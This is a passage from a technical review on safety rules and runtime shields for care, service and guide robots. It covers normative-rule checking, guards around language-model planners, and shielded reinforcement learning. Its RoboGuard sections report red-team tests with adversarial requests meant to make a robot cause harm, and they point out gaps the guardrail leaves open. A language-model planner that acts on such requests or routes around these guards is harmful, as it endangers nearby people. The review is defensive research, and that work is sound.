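The brackets could also go the other way, so that each exception applies to everything before it. The last true exception then determines the result, regardless of the earlier ones. Calinescu and colleagues define their version of the language this way. Both readings give the same result for the curtain rule, because a distressed resident who is dressed gets open curtains either way. They differ for S2, where the robot would call the nurse in all four situations with physical problems under the second reading.

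But the second reading causes a new problem in S2, so neither reading suits the whole rule. Suppose the robot encouraged a patient earlier and the patient then finished the repetitions. "Already encouraged" is now the last true exception, so the robot asks how to continue when it should show the next exercise.

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes the active exception in words as the last one whose condition holds, but its formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. An ethicist who reads the description and a programmer who implements the formula would expect different behaviour from the same robot.

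Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, avoid "unless" because of such ambiguities and write a chain of IF, ELSE IF and ELSE, in which the first true condition determines what the robot does. S2 could then become: if there are physical problems, suspend the session and alert the nurse; else if the repetitions are complete, show the next exercise; else if the robot has not yet encouraged the patient, do so; else ask. But the robot might then call a nurse for every sore muscle, which De Sanctis and colleagues wanted to prevent. Asking how bad the pain is would probably solve this better than encouraging the patient.

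### What the tests measured

To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out from the rules which obligation should follow. The system gave the expected obligation in all 750.

This shows that the program implements the rules as written, including the treatment of pain in S2, but not that the rules are right. For example, under the last exception in the printed rule on starting a session, the robot does nothing if it has not yet asked about the door. Read literally, this means the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked, presumably because a "not" was added by mistake. A program that followed this wording would still pass such a test.

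The 750 cases also used simulated perception. The test program supplied the information that a patient was distressed or had refused consent, so the robot didn't have to detect it. Detecting such conditions is probably the hardest part in a real centre. One of the mealtime exceptions depends on whether a sleeping patient is in the REM stage, and another rule depends on whether a patient is "particularly distressed".

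Assadi and Inverardi argue that yes-or-no conditions are too crude for such concepts and propose values between 0 and 1. A resident might rate a top at 0.4 and trousers at 0.5 and set the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. Wearing both adds up to 0.9, which counts as dressed, while a sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) add up to only 0.23. For distress, they combine age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. In their example for a 40-year-old, a heart rate above 153 beats per minute starts to count as high. A patient may also reach that rate by exercising, so even with graded values the robot still has to tell effort from distress.

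A trial on a physical robot covered only rule S2. ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics, used its screen to display an exercise and ask the user how to proceed. The prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the minute's rest. De Sanctis and colleagues present the trial as a proof of concept and report no tests with patients.

### Finding conflicts before the robot starts work

Two ethical rules can be reasonable separately and impossible to obey together. The assistive robot from the ALMI project provides an example. It is a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, and it helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta at home. It can also call for help. Calinescu and colleagues discuss two of its rules:

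- When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When somebody is lying on the floor, the robot calls within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and a minute later the pasta pot boils dry and sets off the smoke alarm. The robot must call for help within two minutes of the alarm, but it may not call for four minutes after the refusal. Any alarm in the first two minutes after the refusal therefore leaves the robot without an allowed action, so the rules are not realizable. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot a minute to call even if the alarm sounds right after the refusal.

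A second, worse problem is that an unconscious person cannot assent, so the original rule forbids the robot to call for help for the people who need it most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer. If it mistakes a groan for an answer, the rule will again stop it from calling for help.

Programs can search for such problems. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) translates the rules into logical formulas for a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a situation in which all the formulas are true. To find a conflict, it looks for a situation that triggers a rule while other rules block the required response. If it finds one, it displays the sequence of events and highlights the clauses that clash.

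A rule is redundant if obeying the other rules always satisfies it. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second requires it to signal at once that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The checker looks for a situation in which the robot obeys the second and third rules but breaks the first. No such situation exists, so the first rule is redundant. If staff later extend the 30 minutes to an hour, they may wrongly expect the robot to have more time, because the other two rules still require it to open the curtains within 20 minutes.

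For ALMI's full set of 39 rules, the analysis took 30 seconds and found three conflicts and no redundancies. Across nine projects with 233 rules, Feng and colleagues found 20 conflicts and eight redundancies in rules that people had already reviewed by hand. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the robot could measure, which helps explain why reviewers miss them.

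The most common problem was a gap in the rules. To find gaps, a person describes an outcome that must not happen, and the checker looks for a way to reach it without breaking any rule. The checker found 38 genuine gaps, at least one in every project. For S2, the person would enter "a patient in pain sees the next exercise", and the checker would immediately find a way to reach that outcome. The checker can only find gaps that lead to outcomes somebody has thought to enter.

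People who don't program also have to be able to read the results. For one ALMI conflict, an early version of the tool listed 15 measured values, but users needed only three. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) cut the list to those three. In a small test, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version.

These checks cover the rules, but a robot can still respond too late. In another ALMI example, the robot finishes part of its current task before it reacts to a fall. A verification program found that this delay could make the robot call for help after 5 minutes, when the limit was 4. SLEEC@run.time can have a similar delay because the robot has to reach a stable state before it can safely switch to an obligation. The designer has to include this waiting time in every deadline.

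### Who decides

A checker can show that two rules conflict, much as SMOF's model checker does for a robot's physical interventions, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. When a patient wants food outside the diet, SLEEC@run.time has the robot explain the diet and deliver the planned meal. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the patient's autonomy and dignity to prevent harm. A dietitian might accept that trade-off, while a patient might object that adults are allowed to choose what they eat.

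Four academic experts were interviewed to validate the nine rules. All four work in areas related to computer science and have published on SLEEC rules. Their comments led to improvements, including a new rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of being tired, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. The experts disagreed on why the robot should withhold medical data unless it has consent. One saw this as a legal requirement, and two saw it as respect for autonomy. The disagreement changed only the rule's label, but it shows that even people from the same field classify values differently.

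Four computer scientists can judge whether a rule is clear and consistent, but they are less able to judge whether a nurse has time for the alerts or whether a patient finds the encouragement patronising. ALMI's developers, by contrast, defined the cooking and emergency tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Feng and colleagues involved an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, among others, in their work on the rules in the nine projects, though all of them were also co-authors.

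It is also unclear how far one person's wishes should count. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) states that SLEEC rules express values that society recognises, not individual preferences. Yet several of the nine rules depend on a preference, such as privacy or silence. It would be sensible to let patients set such preferences and have the centre set the rules about consent, medical data and emergencies after consulting patients and staff. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the robot a valid outcome if the people involved cannot agree on a stable set of rules.

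### Changing the rules while the robot runs

A centre may need to change a rule after the robot has started work, for example because a patient withdraws consent or the nurses receive too many alerts. SLEEC@run.time keeps the rules in a separate file, so an administrator can upload a new version while the robot is running without changing the rest of the software. Casadei and colleagues instead write each exception as an alternative version of a task in the robot's program. Their system switches between these versions during operation, but a new exception with a new response needs new code.

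When rules are easy to change, it is also easy to introduce mistakes. A new exception may conflict with an old rule or depend on something the robot cannot detect. Calinescu and colleagues list it as an open problem how a robot can adapt its rules during operation and keep the guarantees from its development. For changes that people make, checking each rule before upload solves part of the problem. If checking ALMI's 39 rules takes half a minute, there is little reason to skip the check, whether a nurse or a language model proposed the rule. The system should also keep the previous version of the rules and finish or cancel current obligations before it switches, so that it does not drop a promised call to the nurse.

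### Fast enough for manners

The obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the simulated conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. The rule model took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average. The rest was spent passing messages between programs, preparing the request to the model and sending data over Wi-Fi, since the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation.

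De Sanctis and colleagues also generated 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The time for the rule model grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses and stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the sizes. A set as large as the largest they found in the literature took about 15 milliseconds, so size is unlikely to be a problem in practice.

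A delay of a tenth of a second is significant for collision avoidance, though it is hardly noticeable before a greeting and hardly matters when a nurse needs a minute to arrive. If a robot driving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s approach each other, the gap shrinks by 20 cm in 76 milliseconds. The serving robot in the earlier example would need to add that 20 cm to its 1.77 m.

A designer cannot rely on an allowance of 20 cm, because nothing guarantees that the delay will stay within 76 milliseconds. The delay depends on a wireless network and ordinary software, and the measurements do not establish an upper limit for a busy day. The enforcer alone once took 297 milliseconds, although no command to the robot followed. If the network fails, no obligation arrives. The robot may also have to finish a movement before it can respond, which it must not do when somebody steps in front of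 it.

Collision avoidance therefore belongs in a separate shield on the robot, close to the motors. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes this division for a TIAGo in a home-like setting, where onboard sensors and safety mechanisms prevent collisions if the planner mispredicts a person's path. The shield must also be able to override obligations. If the robot has to close the door for a patient's privacy while a visitor is standing in the doorway, the shield must stop the robot until the visitor has moved.

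## A robot planned by a language model: rules written for each scene

Experts could write the care robot's rules in advance because they knew its tasks and its building. A robot that plans with a large language model accepts almost any request in ordinary words, often in rooms that no rule writer has visited. Its shield still needs rules about hazards such as a particular doorway or wet floor, so the question is who writes them.

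### Fixed rules in front of a language model

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a person states each constraint in English, a language model translates it into LTL, and an expert checks the formula. A program then combines the formulas into one automaton. The planner, also a language model, proposes one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, the "safety chip" blocks it and adds the reason to the planner's prompt so that the planner can try something else.

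In one example, the robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. The planner first proposes walking to the bedside table. The chip rejects this step because one rule forbids going there before visiting the bookshelf, and the planner changes the order. When the planner later declares the task finished, the chip rejects that too, because a robot that has put the book on the shelf must eventually visit the television. The chip can enforce this "eventually" rule because the plan has a last step, where the chip can check whether any required action is still undone.

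Yang and colleagues tested the chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage that broke no rule.

| Planner | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90 / 38 | 94 / 30 |
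| Rules in the prompt | 100 / 56 | 100 / 56 |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76 / 84 | 88 / 94 |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 |

Telling the planner the rules is not enough to prevent violations. On a physical Spot, a four-legged robot, a planner with the rules in its prompt broke at least one rule in every run with more than five rules, while the chip with formulas checked by an expert prevented all violations. The table also shows the value of the expert's check, because mistranslated formulas let some violations through and block harmless actions, which lowers the success rate.

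Translating a rule into LTL can introduce subtle mistakes. Yang and colleagues illustrate translation with a rule against picking up the pie before the fish is in the fridge. Their formula uses U ("until"), which also requires the fish to reach the fridge at some point. A robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish obeys the English rule but breaks the formula. Their book example uses a weaker operator without this requirement.

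The chip's rules refer to specific things, such as a particular coffee machine or hallway, so somebody has to write and check them again for another home.

### Rules written from the robot's map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to write the rules for each scene. The system, RoboGuard, starts from a few general rules in English. In the main tests, these were to respect privacy, harm nobody and stay away from potentially hazardous areas. The designer enters the general rules once, along with the commands the robot accepts, such as `goto` (drive to a region) and `inspect` (drive to an object and examine it).

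While it works, the robot builds a map in the form of a graph. The nodes are regions and objects, with people counted as objects, and the links show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object. The second model reads this map, applies each general rule to it step by step, and writes LTL formulas with a reason for each. For one indoor map, they included:

- `G ¬goto(construction_area_1)`, because a person is there and the robot might collide with them.
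- `G ¬inspect(person_1)`, because examining a person would violate their privacy.
- `G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))`, because a robot that enters the doorway must leave it again.

The second model never receives the user's request, so no wording of the request can make it drop a rule. For the same reason, it can't take a harmless purpose into account. The rules for this map forbid inspecting a hammer because someone could use it to hurt a person, so RoboGuard would also block a caretaker's request to check the hammer for damage. Unlike the safety chip, RoboGuard has no expert who checks the formulas before they take effect.

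### A plan for two rooms

Ravichandran and colleagues explain their notation with a map of two regions and a robot whose only command is `goto`. Suppose a person is standing in region 2, and the planner proposes sending the robot to region 1 and then region 2.

1. The map and the command give two basic statements, `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`. The rules can refer to nothing else.
2. The second model applies "harm nobody" to the map and writes the safety specification `G ¬goto(region_2)`.
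3. A program turns this formula into an automaton with two states, "kept" and "broken". The command `goto(region_2)` leads from "kept" to "broken", and no command leads back.
4. The program feeds the plan into the automaton. After `goto(region_1)` the state is still "kept", and after `goto(region_2)` it is "broken".
5. Because the final state is "broken", the program refuses the plan.

If the plan had contained only `goto(region_1)`, the program would have returned it unchanged. When the program refuses a plan, it returns the safety specification, in this case the formula `G ¬goto(region_2)`.

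The formula doesn't determine what the robot should do, since a robot can satisfy it by driving to region 1 or by never moving. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the output as following the original plan as closely as safety permits, but their published algorithm neither keeps the harmless first step nor looks for an alternative. Another component therefore has to choose the fallback action. The simplest solution would be to send the formula back to the planner, as the safety chip does with its explanations.

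The algorithm also doesn't check whether any plan can satisfy the rules. If the second model wrote two contradictory formulas, the program would refuse every plan and return an unsatisfiable specification. A satisfiability check like the one for the care robot's rules would catch this.

### Tests in offices and outdoors

The test robot was a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research platform. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote both the plans and the rules. Most tests used simulated maps based on a laboratory, an office floor and the grounds of an office park. The researchers randomly added or removed regions and objects on these maps. They requested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, and worded each request in ten ways. With three types of environment, this gave 210 runs per setting.

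Against adversarial prompts, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92.3 to 2.3 percent, or about five runs in 210. In the hardest setting, the rate was 5.2 percent. When the researchers worded the same requests plainly, the planner carried out only 1.3 percent of them even without RoboGuard.

In a separate test on maps of the office building, the researchers had the second model write its formulas without first reasoning step by step. Failures rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent, and to 25.7 percent when they also made the model's output more random. The added randomness had no effect on the version that reasoned first.

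On the physical robot, all 35 harmful requests led to unsafe plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. Ravichandran and colleagues say this result was better than the one in simulation because they had made the simulated maps harder. With only 35 runs, zero observed failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent.

All the safe tasks succeeded, both in simulation and on the robot. They included counting chairs, finding a lost computer and checking whether a door was closed, and none required the robot to approach anyone. This matters for service robots because the generated rules often close off a whole region when a person is in it, which would prevent a serving robot from reaching an occupied table.

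The designer can change this by changing the general rules. For a disaster-response scenario, Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the three rules with two, one against obstructing first responders and one against entering hazardous areas. The robot could then carry out tasks such as assessing the people at the scene, and unsafe plans still fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent. A restaurant would need its own rules, perhaps "approach guests slowly and stop beside the table", and a map detailed enough to show the table and the chair separately.

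### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of the last stage always satisfies the generated safety specification, whatever the planner proposes. If the software implements the algorithm correctly, every remaining failure must come from the rules or the map. They found that the second model failed mostly on rules about the order of events and on objects with more than one use, such as the hammer. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 review, warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safety if its assumptions about the environment are wrong.

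One trial on the physical robot shows how little the theorem guarantees. The robot was asked to find a person and drive into them. At first its map was empty, so the second model wrote no rules, and RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. The theorem still held, because every plan satisfies an empty set of rules. After the robot detected a person and added them to the map, the second model wrote a rule to protect them, and RoboGuard blocked the approach.

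The trial ended well because the robot detected the person early enough. If someone stepped out of a doorway one metre ahead, the robot would not yet have a rule to protect them. A later system from the same group took an average of 4.1 seconds to derive rules from a camera image. In that time, a robot driving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would close a gap of more than 10 m. Generating rules this way is far too slow to prevent collisions, though the rules can keep a robot out of a room.

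RoboGuard's rules leave another gap because they restrict commands rather than the robot's position. The `goto` command finds its own shortest route, so if a third room lies behind region 2, `goto(region_3)` satisfies `G ¬goto(region_2)` but still sends the robot past the person. The `inspect` command also moves the robot. In one outdoor example, the rules forbid `goto(sidewalk_2)` because of a pedestrian but allow a request to inspect the bench on that sidewalk.

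The doorway rule has the same weakness. Any other command at the next step, including `answer`, satisfies its literal wording. Since `answer` makes the robot reply to the user without moving, the robot could obey the rule and stay in the doorway.

The safety chip avoids this problem because its formulas describe where the robot is, in statements such as `agent_at(hallway)`. RoboGuard could avoid it too if the program checked the whole route instead of the destination, but it would still check the plan rather than the robot's movements. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that RoboGuard filters plans before execution and doesn't govern execution or recovery.

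### How good are the generated rules?

Most service robot users mean no harm, so everyday hazards are probably a more relevant test than malicious requests. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, ran RoboGuard on 230 household and assistance commands. It accepted 39 percent of the unsafe commands and only 74.7 percent of the safe ones. In a household simulator, it accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks.

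These results call for some caution because Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark and were promoting a rival system, SafeGate. They also describe RoboGuard's rules as written in advance, but RoboGuard generates them from the map, so the version they tested may have differed from the original.

RoboGuard accepted all ten simulated tasks in which the danger lay in missing information. Such failures are plausible, since someone might ask the robot to bring a person a bottle without saying what is in it. RoboGuard can only accept or refuse a command, but SafeGate can also ask a question. SafeGate's language model looks for hazards in the command, the room and the person served, and lists missing information. A fixed procedure then determines whether to accept, refuse or ask. SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8 percent of the safe ones, but it asked a question for only 28.3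 percent of the ambiguous ones.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a later system from RoboGuard's group that derives rules from camera images and needs no map in advance. If a wet-floor sign appears in the image, for example, a vision-language model marks the floor as safe and the area around the sign as unsafe. A second program finds both areas in the image and transfers them to a grid with 20 cm cells. A filter then corrects the robot's velocity to keep it in the safe cells.

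| Cause of failure | Simulation, 60 runs | Physical Spot robot, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late rule | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Rule applied to the wrong place | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Filter did not enforce the rule | 0% | 0% |

The failures came from the rules and perception, never from enforcement, as one would expect from RoboGuard's theorem. On the physical robot, locating the hazard was a bigger problem than recognising it. When a language model wrote the rules before the robot entered the simulated building, the robot handled only 16.6 percent of the unsafe tasks correctly, compared with 93.3 percent for CORE.

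CORE estimates a cell's safety as the share of its observations that are "safe", and accepts the cell if that share is at least 0.5. Suppose the camera has recorded 10 points in a cell as ordinary floor before the model detects the sign. The filter then closes the cell only after 11 "unsafe" points. This protects the robot from a single false alarm, but a correct rule may take effect late.

CORE comes with a probabilistic guarantee that at least 90 percent of journeys will be safe. The researchers calculated this from the model's error rates on 100 images from their own experiments. The guarantee no longer applies in a building where the model recognises fewer hazards, for instance because the signs are in an unfamiliar language.

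### Choosing from a list and checking over time

A language model might make fewer mistakes if it chose from a list of approved rules instead of writing new ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* for a robot arm at a table, with 93 rules and 150 combinations of task and scene. Their selection program, a small trained network, found 37.5 percent of the rules that applied and chose exactly the right set in 4 of the 150 cases (2.7 percent). A simple search for rules with similar wording found 24.3 percent of the rules that applied and never got the whole set right.

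Wu and colleagues therefore added an inspector, a vision-language model that examines each plan and restores missing rules. After three failed inspections, the robot calls a person. The best version of the inspector restored 98.1 percent of the missing rules and judged 97.7 percent of the plans correctly. However, when it rightly rejected a plan, its full correction was exactly right only 67.1 percent of the time. In a separate trial in which the system learned from its corrections, human reviewers considered the final plan both safe and complete in at most five scenes in any batch of ten. Each rule can be trusted because it comes from an approved list, but a learned model still chooses which rules to apply and can choose wrongly.

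Hazards that develop over several steps are harder still. *RoboSafe* (2025) generates small programs that check each action against the scene and the robot's recent actions. For example, a check might require the robot to turn a hot stove off within two steps of turning it on. The deadline makes the rule enforceable. In simulation, the system reduced the execution rate of immediately hazardous instructions from 84.1 to 4.8 percent. On longer tasks, it raised the share of safe plans from 10 to only 36.7 percent. It also lowered success on harmless tasks from 96.2 to 89 percent. Unlike RoboGuard's second model, RoboSafe's guard is given the user's instruction, which is needed to work out which steps belong together.

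### When to trust a formula

A formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the most accurate setup for one small language model produced valid LTL in 92.8 percent of cases but the correct meaning in only 67.1 percent. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in their review of the field, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. On one benchmark they cite, language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of descriptions into a standard language for planning problems.

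One response is to withhold doubtful formulas. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate each formula back into English and compare the result with the original instruction. They also repeat the translation five times and count how often the results agree. They combine these two signals into a score and set the acceptance threshold so that the expected share of instructions whose formula is wrong but accepted stays below a chosen limit.

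With a limit of 10 percent, the method accepted 34.7 percent of the formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time limits. The limit applies to wrong acceptances as a share of all instructions, so up to about 10 of every 35 accepted formulas could be wrong, which is far too many for a safety rule. For LTL, where 50 to 65 percent of the translations were wrong, the method accepted nothing at that limit. Part of the error comes from the benchmark, in which 114 instructions have conflicting reference answers.

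Wang and colleagues translate tasks rather than safety rules. When their method withholds a task formula, the robot stays where it is, which is usually harmless. If a system withheld a safety formula, the robot would keep driving with one rule fewer, as in the trial with the empty map. A system that withholds doubtful safety rules therefore needs a strict default, such as staying out of the room until a person has confirmed the rule.

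## A guide robot for blind users: training the policy with the shield

Most of the shields described so far correct a finished planner or policy. Engineers who train their own policy can also run the shield during training, so the policy learns while the shield blocks some of its actions. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, tested both arrangements on a four-legged robot that leads a blind person by a rigid harness.

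The robot and its user divide the work as a guide dog and its handler do. The user knows the way and calls out "forward", "left", "right" or "stop". The robot follows the corridor, avoids obstacles and makes up for turn commands that come too early or too late. At each step, a learned policy assigns probabilities to ten possible actions, including a step forward, a 10° turn, a sidestep and a diagonal step.

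### Predicting the paths of robot and user

A robot that fits through a gap may still pull the person behind it into the door frame. The shield therefore predicts where both will be after each action. The robot's next position follows directly from the action, but the user reacts with a delay and only gradually returns to their usual place relative to the robot. If ô is the user's position relative to the robot just after the robot moves, and ō is the usual relative position, the model predicts the next relative position as:

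o = α ô + (1 − α) ō

Suppose the user normally walks 0.8 m behind the robot and α is 0.5. When the robot steps 0.3 m forward, the distance grows to 1.1 m. The model predicts that the user then moves 0.15 m forward, which shrinks the distance to 0.95 m. The researchers fitted the model to recordings of three blind or visually impaired people and six sighted people.

The shield then checks each of the ten actions:

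1. It draws a circle around the robot and another around the user, both at their current positions and at their predicted ones.
2. It stretches an outline around all four circles, like a rubber band. The outline also covers the harness and the space that the pair will move through.
3. It works out how far each lidar ray travels before it leaves the outline. If a ray measures less than that, there is an obstacle inside the outline.
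4. In that case, it multiplies the action's probability by a suppression factor β between 0 and 1.

Finally, the shield rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a step forward a probability of 0.6, a diagonal step 0.3 and stopping 0.1, and a box makes only the step forward risky. With β = 0.5, the probability of stepping forward falls to 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. With β = 0, the robot cannot step forward, and the probability of a diagonal step rises to 0.75. With β = 1, the shield has no effect.

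The published procedure doesn't cover the case where every action is risky, for example because a passer-by is already standing inside the outline. If β is positive, all the probabilities shrink by the same factor and the rescaling restores them, so the shield has no effect. If β is 0, all the probabilities become 0 and the program cannot rescale them. A realizability check, like the one for the navigation robot, would reveal this gap. The simplest fix is to make the robot stop in that case.

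### Fewer collisions, and a policy that would not learn

The researchers trained policies with different values of β in simulated buildings. They then tested every policy with full suppression (β = 0), except for one that never had a shield. Each entry gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, followed by the average number of collisions per episode.

| β in training | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
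|---|---|---|
| 0 (full suppression) | learning diverged | learning diverged |
| 0.1 | 96 / 0.04 | 68 / 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 84 / 1.46 | 84 / 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 88 / 1.80 | 64 / 2.52 |
| 1 (no shield in training) | 92 / 1.40 | 72 / 3.16 |
| 1, and no shield in the test | 32 / 8.20 | 52 / 3.96 |

Adding the shield to a policy trained without one raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32 to 92 percent with perfect sensors and from 52 to 72 percent with noisy ones. With noisy sensors, mild suppression during training (β = 0.5) gave the best result, 84 percent. With full suppression, training failed altogether, and Kim and colleagues suspect that this was because the policy could not explore enough.

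The shield clearly helps at deployment, but the best value of β is less certain. The results don't rise or fall steadily with β, and the table doesn't show how much they vary between training runs. That variation could be large, since the policy without any shield had fewer than half as many collisions when the sensors were noisy as when they were perfect.

For the physical robot, the researchers used β = 0.5 in training and β = 0 in operation. One sighted person wearing an eye mask completed three indoor routes of 121 to 146 m without a collision. The researchers report that the shield can still fail because of the lidar's blind spots, and that the user model does not fit someone who stops to chat. This is an early result, and the blind participants only helped collect data for the model.

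### Guide robots since 2023

One of the blind spots is above the robot. A robot half a metre tall can walk under a low branch that can hit the user in the face. In *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mounted a smartphone with a depth sensor on the user's chest. When the phone detects a nearby obstacle, its command to brake or turn replaces the planner's command.

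Six blindfolded sighted people walked down a hallway with three obstacles on the floor and two hanging. They averaged 3.33 collisions without help, 2.00 with the robot alone and 1.33 with the robot and phone. Adding the phone increased their time from 36 seconds to 52, but five of the six preferred it. When they bent down to follow the robot, the phone pointed at the floor and missed the hanging obstacles.

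The fixed priority of the phone's command creates another risk. In one of the researchers' example scenes, the phone detects a hanging lamp but misses a cabinet on the floor. The phone's command overrides the planner that accounts for the cabinet, so a turn away from the lamp could lead into the cabinet. A shield that checked the phone's command against both sets of sensor data would avoid this.

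*Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) describes a quieter and more stable gait, developed after interviews with seven guide dog handlers and a trainer. Noise matters because blind people use sound to orient themselves.

### Oscillation and dependence

A policy trained without a shield has no information about the corrections the shield will make. Suppose its best route leads straight past a box, but the shield requires more room for the user. The policy outputs a step forward, and the shield makes the robot sidestep. The policy then steers back towards its route, and the shield intervenes again. Control engineers call this chattering. In the navigation tests described earlier, the robots that swung back and forth until time ran out had a similar problem. A blind user would feel every swing through the harness and might mistake it for a signal to turn.

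Training with the shield can prevent this, because a policy that loses time through oscillation learns to take another route. However, the policy may also learn to depend on the shield. If the shield turns every dangerous step into a harmless one, no collisions occur during training, and the policy does not learn to avoid proposing such steps.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies with different kinds of shields and tested them with the shield on and off. They concluded that training with a shield "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also found that policies learned better with shields that use a precomputed safe set and hand over to a backup controller than with shields that make the smallest possible correction.

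One remedy is to withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that when the researchers switched the shield off suddenly, the policies turned out to have relied on it too heavily. The researchers therefore also tried lowering the probability that the shield acts as training progressed. This approach suits cases where the shield is stricter than necessary and a violation does little harm, which is rarely true of a robot leading a blind person.

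### Which action should the learner record?

A reinforcement learning program improves a policy using records of what happened, each containing a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. If the policy proposes a step forward and the shield replaces it with a sidestep, the engineer has to decide which action to record.

If the record contains the proposed action, the program treats the shield as part of the world. It learns that proposing a step forward near a box moves the robot sideways and earns a good reward. This is correct as long as the shield is there, but the policy can come to depend on the shield because the program rewards it for a dangerous proposal.

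If the record contains the executed action, the program learns that sidestepping is good but learns nothing about stepping forward, so the policy may keep proposing to step forward. On-policy methods also cannot use this option, because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. They weight each action by the probability that the policy gave it, and the policy may have given the sidestep a probability near zero. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore record the proposed action for on-policy methods and allow either action for other methods.

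*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies shields that choose the nearest allowed action. It compares treating the shield as part of the world with treating it as the last stage of the policy. In theory, the best achievable return (total reward) is the same either way. For one common family of methods, which choose actions at random from learned probabilities and estimate only how good each situation is, the individual learning steps are also identical.

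For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, the two approaches differ because of a problem the researchers call action aliasing. Suppose the shield allows the robot to drive at most 0.4 m. Proposals of 0.5 m and 0.9 m both become 0.4 m and earn the same reward, even though 0.5 m was closer to being safe. If the shield is part of the policy, the learning signal for moving from 0.9 m toward 0.5 m disappears completely. If the shield is part of the world, the signal disappears only if the reward estimates are perfect, and in practice their errors leave some signal.

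The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.5 m receives a penalty of 0.01 and one of 0.9 m receives a penalty of 0.25, so the policy learns to propose shorter distances. In four simulated tasks, treating the shield as part of the world was more reliable without such a remedy. With suitable remedies, the other approach matched or outperformed it but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

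In a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles, the penalty slightly worsened the results of one of the two learning methods. A serving robot that has to pass close to chairs faces the same problem, so its designer should keep the penalty small or test it at several strengths.

### Experiments with a small drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured oscillation and dependence in a simulation where a drone had to fly a figure of eight. The course extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a policy that followed it exactly would keep running into the limits. Before each action, the shield simulated the next 20 steps to check that the drone could still reach a safe state.

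The researchers changed the training by running the shield during it, penalising corrections and starting each episode in a state from which the drone could stay safe. The table compares policies trained with all three changes and policies trained with none. The highest possible return is 250. Jerkiness is the rate at which the drone's commands changed with the shield on.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield | Jerkiness | Training steps that broke a limit |
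|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No shield, penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
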